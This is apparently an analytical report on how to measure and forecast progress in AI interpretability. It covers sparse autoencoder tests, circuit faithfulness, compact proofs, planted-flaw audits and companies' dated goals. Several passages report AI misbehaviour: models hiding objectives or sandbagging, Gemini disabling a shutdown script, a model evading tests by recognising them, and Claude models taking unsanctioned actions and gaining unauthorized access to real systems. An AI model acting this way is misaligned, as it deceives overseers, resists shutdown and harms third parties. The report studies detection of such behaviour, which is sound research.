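Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that real SAEs can have a similar problem. They generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four types of SAE on it. Each type accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activity, but three found only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common, and the fourth found 43%.

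They then trained SAEs on real language models with some components fixed at random values or kept close to them. These partly random SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones on standard tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily an AI could describe the features and 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts. In one version, the features' directions could still turn by up to 37 degrees from their random starting points, which leaves some room for real learning. But a test that barely separates the two kinds of SAE seems unable to certify that an SAE has found the right features.

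SAEs can also score high on loss recovered with little training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), cutting the training data to a tenth lowered the score only from 97.7% to 97.2%. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, treats accurate reconstruction with few active features as necessary but not sufficient. A forecaster could reasonably treat loss recovered the same way, as a minimum requirement alongside a harder one.

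### Circuit faithfulness

Suppose a model has to complete "When Anna and Ben went to the café, Ben gave a book to", and a researcher proposes that a particular circuit makes it output "Anna". The researcher runs the model on a similar sentence with a different right answer, say "Clara", and records its activity. Then they run the original sentence again, but overwrite everything outside the circuit with the recorded activity. If the circuit alone is responsible for the output, the model should still favor "Anna" just as strongly.

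Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, define the faithfulness of a circuit *C* as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m* is how strongly the model prefers "Anna" to "Clara". *N* is the whole network, and ∅ is the network with everything overwritten. If the whole network prefers "Anna" by 3 points, the overwritten one by −1 and the circuit by 2.6, the circuit's faithfulness is (2.6 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.9. It can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out parts that were making the answer worse.

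Larger circuits tend to be more faithful, so Mueller and colleagues test circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. One of their two scores is the average distance between faithfulness and 1:

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k) \rvert \, dk$$

Here *k* is the share of connections in the circuit, and 0 is the best possible score. Later in 2025 the benchmark became the basis of a contest, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Three teams entered methods for finding circuits, and the organizers scored the methods on test data the teams had not seen.

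| Task and model | Random circuits | Best method in the original benchmark | Best contest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name, GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Multiple choice about colours, Qwen-2.5 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Multiple choice about colours, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Easy science questions, Gemma-2 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
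| Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.18 | No entry |

Several scores are so close to perfect that there is little left to forecast, but they are less impressive than they look because the average gives as much weight to circuits with 50–100% of the connections as to all smaller ones combined. A method could fail completely with circuits of up to 1% of the connections, work perfectly from 2% upwards, and still score about 0.015, where 0 is perfect. Someone who cares about small circuits, the only ones a person could hope to study part by part, should specify a size.

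A faithful circuit may also be the wrong one. Mueller and colleagues trained one model to use a known circuit, the kind of check that Jonas and Kording had recommended to neuroscientists. They measured how often each method ranked a connection in the true circuit above one outside it, which is equivalent to the c index used for heart disease. The best method scored 0.81, where guessing would give 0.5. The method that tied for the best CMD on GPT-2 scored only 0.28, lower than the random circuits' 0.44. They had to run it on fewer examples because it was so slow, which may partly explain its low score. The result shows that CMD and this score can disagree badly, though it comes from only one model.

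Even a correct circuit is only a list of connections, and a researcher can identify one without explaining what any of the connections do. In the benchmark's other track, the researcher must propose an algorithm, such as adding two-digit numbers by carrying the one, and say where in the network each step happens. For example, 17 + 25 requires carrying a one, but 30 + 47 does not. If the researcher has found where the model stores the carried one, copying the activity there from the model's run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25 should make it answer 32 instead of 42.

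Even at the most favourable layer, the best methods made the model answer as the carrying algorithm predicts in 44% of cases for Gemma-2 and 65% for Llama-3.1. When the methods had to locate the position of the right answer in an easy science question, they reached 88% and 84%. SAE features reached 70% and 67% on that task, less than the model's unprocessed activations. A low score could mean that the method missed the carried one or that the model adds in some other way, as Anthropic's Claude does. A high score can also be misleading, because a flexible enough way of translating activity into an algorithm's terms can make a network appear to follow an algorithm that it doesn't use. One team in the contest improved the results by using more flexible translations.

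### Compact proofs

Anyone can prove how accurate a small model is by running it on every possible input, without understanding how it works. Proving the trivial bound, that its accuracy is at least 0%, takes no computation. Compact proofs use an explanation of the model to prove a good lower bound on its accuracy with much less computation than checking every input.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a method in which researchers write a program, called a verifier, that takes a model's parameters and an explanation of the model and calculates a provable lower bound on the model's accuracy. They score the explanation by how much computation the proof requires and how close the bound is to the model's real accuracy. A wrong explanation can weaken the bound but can't make it false, because the verifier checks the explanation against the parameters.

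Suppose a model reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to name the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Someone proposes that the model pays most attention to the largest number and copies it. A simplified proof based on this explanation would check that the larger number attracts more attention in each of the 2,016 possible pairs, and that the model copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. This takes about 8,000 times fewer checks than testing every input. If the model is right 99.9% of the time and the proof guarantees 95%, the explanation accounts for most of what the model does.

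*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the idea on very small models that had learned this kind of task. It found preliminary evidence that a better understanding of the model leads to shorter proofs, and that more faithful explanations give tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was the many small errors that no explanation accounts for. These would mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to assume the worst case, in which they all favour the wrong answer. They also build up from one step to the next, which would make the guarantee useless for a large model. One possible remedy is to estimate what happens in a typical case instead of requiring a strict proof.

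The proofs published so far concern small models with artificial tasks, so forecasters should probably assign a low probability to someone producing a useful proof for a leading language model within a few years. The measure is still attractive for forecasting because a computer can determine both numbers without a panel's judgment.

But a short proof doesn't always require an explanation. If the model in the example ignored the order of the four numbers, a verifier could check each combination once and do about 1/22 of the work, without anyone knowing how the model finds the largest number. A search program might also find a short proof that no person can follow. The fair baseline is therefore the shortest proof that people can get from such shortcuts, not a check of all 16.8 million inputs.

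### Prediction from explanations

An explanation should help people answer what-if questions about a model. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example. Google's Gemma-3-27B had to describe a short piece of code containing the function randomNum(10, 2). It said the function returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. A plausible explanation is that the names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", misled the model. If so, neutral names should prevent the mistake. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with the original names and in only 1 of 30 when the names were "a" and "b".

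Karvonen and colleagues automated this process. An AI agent searched a model's answers to real users' prompts for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause, for one or two dollars per case. This produced thousands of questions with known answers. Another AI then had to predict, without running the experiment, whether a given edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as a change if it moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as no change if the frequency moved by at most 15.

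The predictor saw either the conversation alone or the conversation plus the output of one of three interpretability tools. The tools were a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and two AI models trained to describe another model's activity in words. None of them improved predictions for either of the two models studied, whether the predictor came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. In cases where the edited part did cause the behaviour, one tool's output made that link explicit only 0.6% of the time.

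This is fairly strong evidence, because the researchers had good reason to hope for a better result. Several of them had helped build the tools. Sam Marks, who supervised the work, had earlier argued that classifying prompts was the wrong test for SAEs, and this test was much closer to explaining behaviour. The test excluded steering and other ways of changing the model's activity, because the researchers considered these too close to running the experiment. Those methods might have done better.

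*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested prediction on models whose rules the researchers had chosen. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, based on one to four of its ten listed attributes. A third of the models also learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third to give a false explanation, and a third learned no explanation. An AI saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict 90 others. The table shows the percentage it got right, with a margin of error of about two points.

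| What the predictor had besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own account of its reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP, which estimates how much each attribute affects the decision | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| No AI, just a vote among simple rules that fit the ten decisions | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

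If the model is honest, asking it works best. Zhong and colleagues warn that a tool can therefore look useful in a study that doesn't compare it with asking. RelP was the best of the tools for looking inside the model and added about four to six points. That gain is less impressive given that a simple program that never looked inside the model (last row) came within about three points of RelP, and almost matched it when the explanations were false. However, the program was given the form of the rules in advance. On rules with four attributes, all the methods scored about 57–61%, not far above guessing.

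Predicting a model's behaviour well doesn't require understanding its internals. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and the models' predictions improved a great deal. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the behaviour equally well, so the improvement apparently came from learning patterns in the behaviour, not from special knowledge of the model's own workings. A forecast about explanations should therefore compare the same predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation, as in the before-and-after exam for sleep physiologists.

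### Planted-problem audits

In the best-known planted-problem audit, from 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit weaknesses in how its answers were scored and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams investigating the model discovered its hidden objective. Some of the study's methods don't require access to the model's internal activity. For instance, an auditor can have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal things it has learned to hide as an assistant.

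Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but all four studied the same model, and one model is far too few to estimate a success rate. The exercise also included no problem-free models, so it could not measure how often the teams would have raised a false alarm.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included innocent models, and the auditors did much worse. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners gave a team of three or four people five models. Two were sandbagging, which means performing below their real ability on tests, and three were innocent but had distracting habits. After 160 person-hours, the auditors were right about only one model. They missed one of the sandbaggers and accused all three innocent models. With 80 more person-hours and permission to retrain the models, they were right about two. Declaring all five innocent would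 have given three correct answers but caught no sandbaggers.

The auditors restored the full ability of both sandbagging models by training them on a single correct answer to a test question. But this training sometimes also improved models that hadn't been sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. The auditors therefore reached an intervention milestone without being able to reliably identify which models had the flaw.

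Human audits are expensive, and the same people can't repeat one once they know the answer, so researchers have turned to AI auditors. In July 2025 Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent holding hundreds of conversations at once had found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Six months later Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested one person working with an AI agent. The pair identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of two models that were not. This task was easier than the British exercise because the models had not been trained to hide their sabotage.

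Sheshadri and colleagues built the largest test so far. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, in 56 models and trained the models not to disclose them. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The rate rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second AI to write varied pieces of text for the model to continue. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity did worse than this tool. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped little overall, and steering the models towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models reported faults they didn't have.

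The exceptions included a group of models biased against regulating AI. The auditor found this bias in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and 8 of 16 with an SAE, but it found it in 15 of 16 when a second AI wrote openings for the model's replies. The auditor was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and often failed to use its tools well. More capable auditors might get more out of them.

The way researchers plant a flaw affects the result at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor found 51.3% of the flaws in the easiest type of model and 22.2% in the hardest, although the behaviours were the same. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), a study of medical AI models with planted biases, the auditor without access to a model's internal activity tended to do better when the model talked more readily about its bias (a correlation of 0.79). A forecaster who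 doesn't specify how the flaws will be planted therefore leaves much of the test's difficulty undefined.

Auditors can succeed without understanding much. They may get the model to confess, or include one lucky answer among ten guesses. They can also write a convincing report from worthless evidence. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) gave an AI auditor evidence from inside a model, and its reports cited an average of 10.13 pieces. With the information about which pieces were relevant shuffled, the reports still cited an average of 9.65, so a judge who saw only the reports could easily have been impressed by either set.

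The test itself can also reveal the flaw. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes precautions against this. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could send patients' data to a model and see its predictions, but the software hid the code that added the flaw. The researchers also checked all 32 models beforehand to make sure flawed and clean versions returned answers and error messages in the same form.

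### Objections and replies

Nobody has a list of the true features or circuits of a large language model, so in most cases there is nothing to check an explanation against, and it is hard to tell whether the measures themselves work. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six standard tests of sparse autoencoder (SAE) quality. At some settings, two of them gave worse scores the longer an SAE was trained. Chanin also trained four similar SAEs three times each. On nine of the measures, a different SAE scored best each time. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that another measure hardly distinguished trained SAEs from random activity.

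Researchers usually respond by creating cases where the answer is known, such as Korznikov's artificial features, Mueller's model with a known circuit and Zhong's planted rules. Karvonen and colleagues add that people need interpretability tools most where nothing else can check the answer, for example to find out whether a model secretly suspected that it was being tested. Researchers can instead score a tool on similar questions with known answers, and a tool that fails on those deserves less trust on the questions they can't check. This seems right, as long as the two sets of questions are similar.

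Some researchers make a more modest case for the tools, as a source of ideas that people can then test by other means. They think it would be unfair to expect a tool to identify the right idea by itself. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a tool had suggested why a model behaved oddly. In one, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained prompts translated into English with the replies left in the original language. In all four cases, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are too few to settle whether the tools are useful for this, but they show that tools used to suggest ideas should also be compared with a baseline, such as a model's guesses without the tool.

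Explanations can also fail outside the examples used to find them. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method for making models explain themselves that improved results by 35 percentage points on questions where researchers had planted a hint, but by only 2 points on a more general set. Secret test data help reveal such failures, although they often closely resemble the public data. The hidden test for the "Anna" task, for example, uses new names and objects in the same kind of sentence.

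The hardest objection to answer is that planted flaws differ from natural ones. Training a model narrowly on one flaw tends to leave obvious traces, so an auditor can often succeed by looking in the model's activity for concepts unrelated to the prompt. Natural behaviour may leave no such trace. Gemma's mistake about randomNum came from words in the prompt, so an auditor would learn nothing new from a tool that reports those words.

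Zhong and colleagues reply that planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones, so methods that fail on planted flaws are unlikely to succeed on natural ones. This is a good reason to take failures seriously, but a method that finds planted flaws may still miss natural ones. The argument also assumes that planted flaws are easier to find, and Taylor and colleagues point out that theirs may have been harder, because people designed them to fool the auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues address this uncertainty by planting each behaviour in several ways, which at least shows how much the results depend on the way it was planted.

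Karvonen's experiments on prompts do not use planted flaws, but they only work for behaviour that someone can switch on or off by editing a prompt. The three tools that failed in these experiments had all helped auditors in earlier tests with planted flaws.

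## Dated targets from AI companies, 2025 to 2026

Two chief executives set target dates for interpretability in 2025, but neither named a test that would show whether the target had been met. In 2026 Anthropic set itself a more specific, shorter-term goal, which was due on 1 October.

### Amodei's two dates

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Earlier in the essay he gave a longer estimate for something that sounds very similar. He would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035) interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, which he called a true "MRI for AI".

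The MRI may be the harder of the two, since it has to work on very advanced AI, and diagnosing a problem can mean finding its cause as well as noticing it. But the dates may also differ because 2027 was Anthropic's target and the 2030s were Amodei's expectation. If so, it would be unfair to score 2027 as his forecast.

"By 2027" is ambiguous too. Strictly, it means by 1 January 2027, which is less than four weeks away. Many people would take it to mean by the end of 2027, which would give Anthropic another year.

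Amodei acknowledged that researchers still had far to go. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts, so the company had perhaps found 3% of them. Its researchers had traced only a few circuits, mostly by hand, and expected there to be millions. He was encouraged by a recent audit in which some of the teams that found a planted problem had used interpretability tools. He considered the work urgent because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

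He also argued against requiring companies to scan their models, partly because it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". It is similarly unclear how to judge his 2027 goal. "Most model problems" is a share of a total that nobody knows, because the total includes problems nobody has found.

### Ho's forecast for 2028

Eric Ho runs Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools and whose investors include Anthropic. In 2025 the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published an interview with him, *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. Sonya Huang, one of the hosts, said in her introduction that Ho predicts "we'll fully decode neural nets by 2028". Ho himself said "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out" in a quick-fire round at the end, and told the hosts to hold him to it. Huang's "by 2028" could be read as setting the deadline a year earlier than Ho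 did.

Huang asked when people would confidently understand "the features, the circuits, the patterns, the weights" of a neural network. Ho replied that success might not look like that, and researchers might first need a new idea of what a network's basic units are. He may well be right, since later evidence suggests that many concepts do not lie along single directions. But his answer dropped the only criteria in the question, so a judge in 2028 would have to decide what "it all" means.

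Earlier in the interview, Ho did mention a possible measure, the percentage of a network that researchers can explain by reconstructing it. He said they can already explain some of a network this way and can work on raising the percentage. That sounds close to loss recovered, a metric on which a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can score very high while greatly weakening the model.

The other host, Roelof Botha, made the comparison with the Human Genome Project, describing a progression from reading DNA to understanding it and then editing it. Ho agreed and said Goodfire thinks about the analogy a lot. The analogy does not make his date more plausible, because interpretability researchers can already read every number in a network. Ho's forecast is about understanding those numbers, and in genetics, understanding came much more slowly than reading.

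Ho was more cautious in writing. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, he called the timeline "uncertain" and wrote that "success is not guaranteed". He was still hopeful, because researchers can run as many experiments on a network as they can afford, and AI can do the tedious work of labelling the network's parts, so the tools should improve as AI does. He also guessed that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on interpretability full time, which leaves the field room to grow. These are good reasons to expect progress, but they don't help to predict whether it will come by 2028 or 2038.

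### Nanda's doubts and Google DeepMind's narrower goals

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, writing in a personal capacity in May 2025, was much less hopeful. He had once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards against deception by a superintelligent AI, meaning safeguards with something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He no longer believed this, and he thought that no other current line of research would provide such safeguards either.

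One of his main reasons is that it is very hard to prove a negative. If researchers find signs of deception they have learned something, but if they find none, they may simply have missed them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and that a tool catches 60% of deceptive models and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model is deceptive is still

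$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.40}{0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.40} \approx 4\%$$

The tool would have to catch about 99% of deceptive models to bring that down to 0.1%. Anthropic could therefore reach its goal of detecting "most" problems with a tool far too weak for Nanda's purpose, and Nanda could still be right.

Nanda also pointed out that models contain a lot of messy, half-learned behaviour that current explanations leave out, and that a capable AI might learn to hide its thinking from the tools. He was not very confident in his pessimism, and in particular did not feel able to predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. He still wanted to use interpretability alongside other safeguards, because even a weak test is useful if it makes different mistakes from the others.

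In late 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It now picks a problem that matters for safety, finds a task on which it can measure progress, and tries the simplest methods first. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, even when the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. They explained this behaviour without looking inside the model. They read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that the shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

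The team conceded that this broader approach is not really mechanistic interpretability, but thought the label unimportant. The label matters a great deal to a forecaster, because Anthropic could reach its goal with much easier methods if it came to use "interpretability" as broadly as some researchers now do. Amodei defined interpretability as understanding the inner workings of AI systems, and the shutdown result wouldn't count under that definition.

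The team's best example of success came from Anthropic. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but largely because it had become good at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that represented this awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate of bad behavior rose to about 8%. Work on the model's internals had exposed a problem that ordinary testing missed. The method they used, steering, is fairly simple, and SAEs did not improve on it.

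Some researchers thought Google DeepMind was giving up too early. One objected that Newton could not have said in advance what mechanics would be useful for, and would have done worse if he had considered only plans that might produce results within ten years. The team replied that some of the field should continue with open-ended research, but that too many people already preferred it. The team could not rule out that the more ambitious goals would work with enough time and investment.

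### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI, the first author of the 2024 study of SAEs for GPT-4, defended the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Gao compared current methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives scattered and sometimes misleading clues. With a proper debugger, programmers often discover they were wrong about several things at once. He also argued that future AI will probably be very different from today's, and that if developers don't know why a safety method works, they won't know when it is about to stop working.

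His main evidence was OpenAI's work on sparse models, which researchers train from scratch with very few connections so that their circuits are easier to read. The 2022 circuit for completing a sentence with the right name, as in the Anna and Ben example, had more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit has over 1,500. In OpenAI's sparse models, circuits for tasks of roughly similar difficulty need only about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often fully understand one in a day.

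OpenAI also used a somewhat stricter test of faithfulness, replacing everything outside the circuit with average activity from all the training data, where earlier studies had used averages from the task itself. But the comparison with 2022 is not quite fair, as Gao acknowledged, because OpenAI built new models to be readable, while the earlier researchers had to explain an existing one.

Gao said that the strictest measures researchers can think of give every existing method a score of exactly zero, so they have to use weaker ones. He hoped the next big step would be a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a small language model from 2018, which could teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. He set no date for either, and said that full understanding might not be possible. Ho's forecast that researchers will figure everything out in 2028 looks very optimistic, given that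 a leading advocate of full understanding was still hoping for an interpretable GPT-1 at the end of 2025.

One commenter on Gao's essay doubted that the goal makes sense. The commenter argued that a large model absorbs more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. To answer even one question about the model with certainty, researchers would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. If they settle for good but uncertain answers, it is unclear how their work differs from Google DeepMind's. Another commenter defended the ambitious approach, arguing that training a model against a partial detector may teach it to evade the detector, and that a deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

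A prediction market on whether anyone would have a fully understandable model by 2028 led to a similar argument. One participant asked whether the market would resolve as yes if a hostile AI took over the world, solved interpretability for its own purposes and shared the answer with a few captive humans. The market's creator, who had not thought of that, decided that a solution found largely by AI assistants would count, but that the market should resolve as no or be void if AI killed everyone first.

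This is more serious than it sounds, because the participant expected nearly every way of reaching a yes to depend heavily on AI. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. If that happens, how fast people have worked out circuits so far will be a poor guide to progress by 2028, and Ho's date will look less far-fetched.

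Another participant doubted that the market would resolve yes but still wanted people to pursue the research. Small models that people understand completely could show, for instance, whether the assumptions behind SAEs are correct. The market's creator, who had meant it to indicate whether the research was worth doing, replied that a market needs a "bright red line" somewhere. It does, but this line marks only complete success. Research with a 5% chance of complete success could easily be worth funding if the likely partial results are useful.

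### Anthropic's goal for 1 October 2026

Anthropic introduced its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, in February 2026. One goal in the May version concerned "alignment assessments", which examine whether Claude behaves in line with its constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave. By 1 October 2026, Anthropic wrote, these assessments "will incorporate findings from our interpretability research". They would also test the company's methods on intentionally misaligned models, which researchers call model organisms.

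On 19 October, Anthropic reported what it had done and retired the goal. It did not say whether it had met each part, so the last column of the table compares its report with the wording of the goal.

| Promised by 1 October | Reported on 19 October | Met as worded? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the public constitution up to date | Done, under a rule on timing that Anthropic had reworded in July | Yes |
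| Systematically check training data against the constitution | Checked a sample, found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and stopped doing it routinely | Partly |
| Assess Claude's behaviour against the constitution | Now a core part of its automated assessments | Yes |
| Incorporate interpretability findings | Evidence from interpretability "is featured in all recent system cards" | Yes |
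| Validate its methods on intentionally misaligned models | Used such models to test its "alignment arguments", but "not as extensively as we had intended" | Partly |

The word "incorporate" makes the goal very easy to meet. A single paragraph about a model's internal features in its system card, the report a company publishes about a new model, would probably be enough. The finding would not have to be new, reveal a problem, affect the decision to release the model, or go beyond what an auditor could learn by chatting with it. Anthropic had already used interpretability to assess Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, before it set the goal. Francis Collins's prediction about genetic tests for a dozen conditions had the same flaw.

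The part about misaligned models was more demanding and would have been more informative. If Anthropic had planted flaws in many models and published how many its methods found, outsiders could compare the detection rate with the 2027 goal. Anthropic says it did less of this work than it intended, but its public target did not include a number of tests, so outsiders cannot tell how large the shortfall was. The company deserves some credit for mentioning a shortfall that outsiders would probably not have noticed.

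The update also doesn't say whether Anthropic achieved the goal overall, although it describes other goals as completed or "broadly achieved". Anthropic said it retired this goal because it wanted more time to consider which goals are most effective for alignment. It promises in the roadmap to "strive to avoid" weakening its goals because it can't carry them out, but only Anthropic knows how far being unable to carry out this goal was the reason for retiring it. The October version still lists "systematic alignment audits" among the things the company expects to be doing consistently by the time AI can automate research.

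Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, had foreseen the difficulty months earlier in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They pointed out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so it is "grading its own homework". The goals are also non-binding, although Anthropic has said that falling short would reflect poorly on it. Williams and Freund still thought the roadmap valuable because it makes the company's plans more transparent.

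Anthropic also graded itself on another goal that day, and this verdict is much easier to trust because the company had named a baseline in advance and could count the results. It had promised to build an automated system for attacking its own safeguards that would outperform the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. It compared the two on 8 questions and 3 generations of the filters that block help with biological weapons, for 24 comparisons in all. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied it in the other.

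### What outsiders could check

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argues that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an examination of the models' actual training, and the alignment assessment, which uses interpretability. One limitation it lists is that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

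METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside opinion the day after Anthropic retired its goal. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was probably low as of July. But they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

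Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report and did not examine the models. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing and asked only for minor changes. The review is more credible because Anthropic let such an unflattering verdict appear. The reviewers were assessing Anthropic's whole case about misalignment, so their doubts are not only about interpretability. But if Anthropic had tools that reliably detected most problems, its case for low risk would probably depend less on the models being too weak to cause a catastrophe.

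### Where the 2027 goal stands

Several serious problems in 2026 were discovered without interpretability. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and its usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Once, it submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute noticed this from the model's behaviour.

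Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents that the company found by searching records of what its models had done. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorized access to a real system after being told that it was in a simulation. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. That search missed some transcripts in which the model had internet access, including the one with the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

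The first search had therefore found "most" of the known incidents, three out of four, but few people would call it reliable. Anthropic could calculate that share only because it later ran a wider search. To show that interpretability detects most model problems, it would need a similar check, such as counting how many of the problems found by all other methods interpretability had also caught. Its statement that interpretability evidence appears in all recent system cards doesn't provide a detection rate, because it leaves out the problems the methods missed.

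Other AI companies have the same difficulty. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote in September that AI companies do not make standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI.

If "by 2027" means before the year begins, Anthropic will almost certainly miss its goal. In October it called interpretability "an important part" of its assessments, which is much weaker than claiming that it can reliably detect most problems. Tools that read a model's internal activity also did relatively poorly in the largest test so far with deliberately planted problems. If the deadline is the end of 2027, the goal still looks unlikely, though AI that can do interpretability research could change that quickly. Anthropic could also declare success by its own standard, because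 Amodei never said who would judge.

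## Scoring forecasts when only judgment can settle them

When no measurement can settle a forecast, people can still use judgment to score it, and researchers have developed several ways to make that judgment more trustworthy. For example, Dario Amodei could have named judges for Anthropic's 2027 goal, even though nobody can count the problems still hidden in a model.

A hard case for all of them is the forecast that, by the end of 2032, researchers will understand how a particular AI model does arithmetic. Anthropic has already worked out roughly how one of its Claude models adds two numbers. Some researchers might say this is enough. Others would also want to know how the model multiplies and why it gets some long sums wrong.

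### Expert panels

The most obvious method is to ask experts to vote. Before anyone makes a forecast, an organizer writes the criteria, names the judges and gets their consent. At the deadline the judges read the same evidence, vote separately and give their reasons. This avoids the problems with Eliezer Yudkowsky's market, which relies on one person's taste, and Lewis Wolpert's bet, which relies on the Royal Society even though it never agreed to judge.

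Parallel, a forecasting group, wrote rules for a council of experts to settle questions about AI. Under these rules, the members' names are public, Parallel prepares reading material for them, and they decide ordinary yes-or-no questions by majority vote. Their verdicts go into a public dictionary so later judges can see how the council has interpreted a word.

Choosing panel members is hard because the people who know most about a model often work for its developer or helped invent the methods under review. An organizer can exclude anyone who worked on the explanation, include some sceptics, and draw the panel at random from a longer list so that nobody knows whom to lobby.

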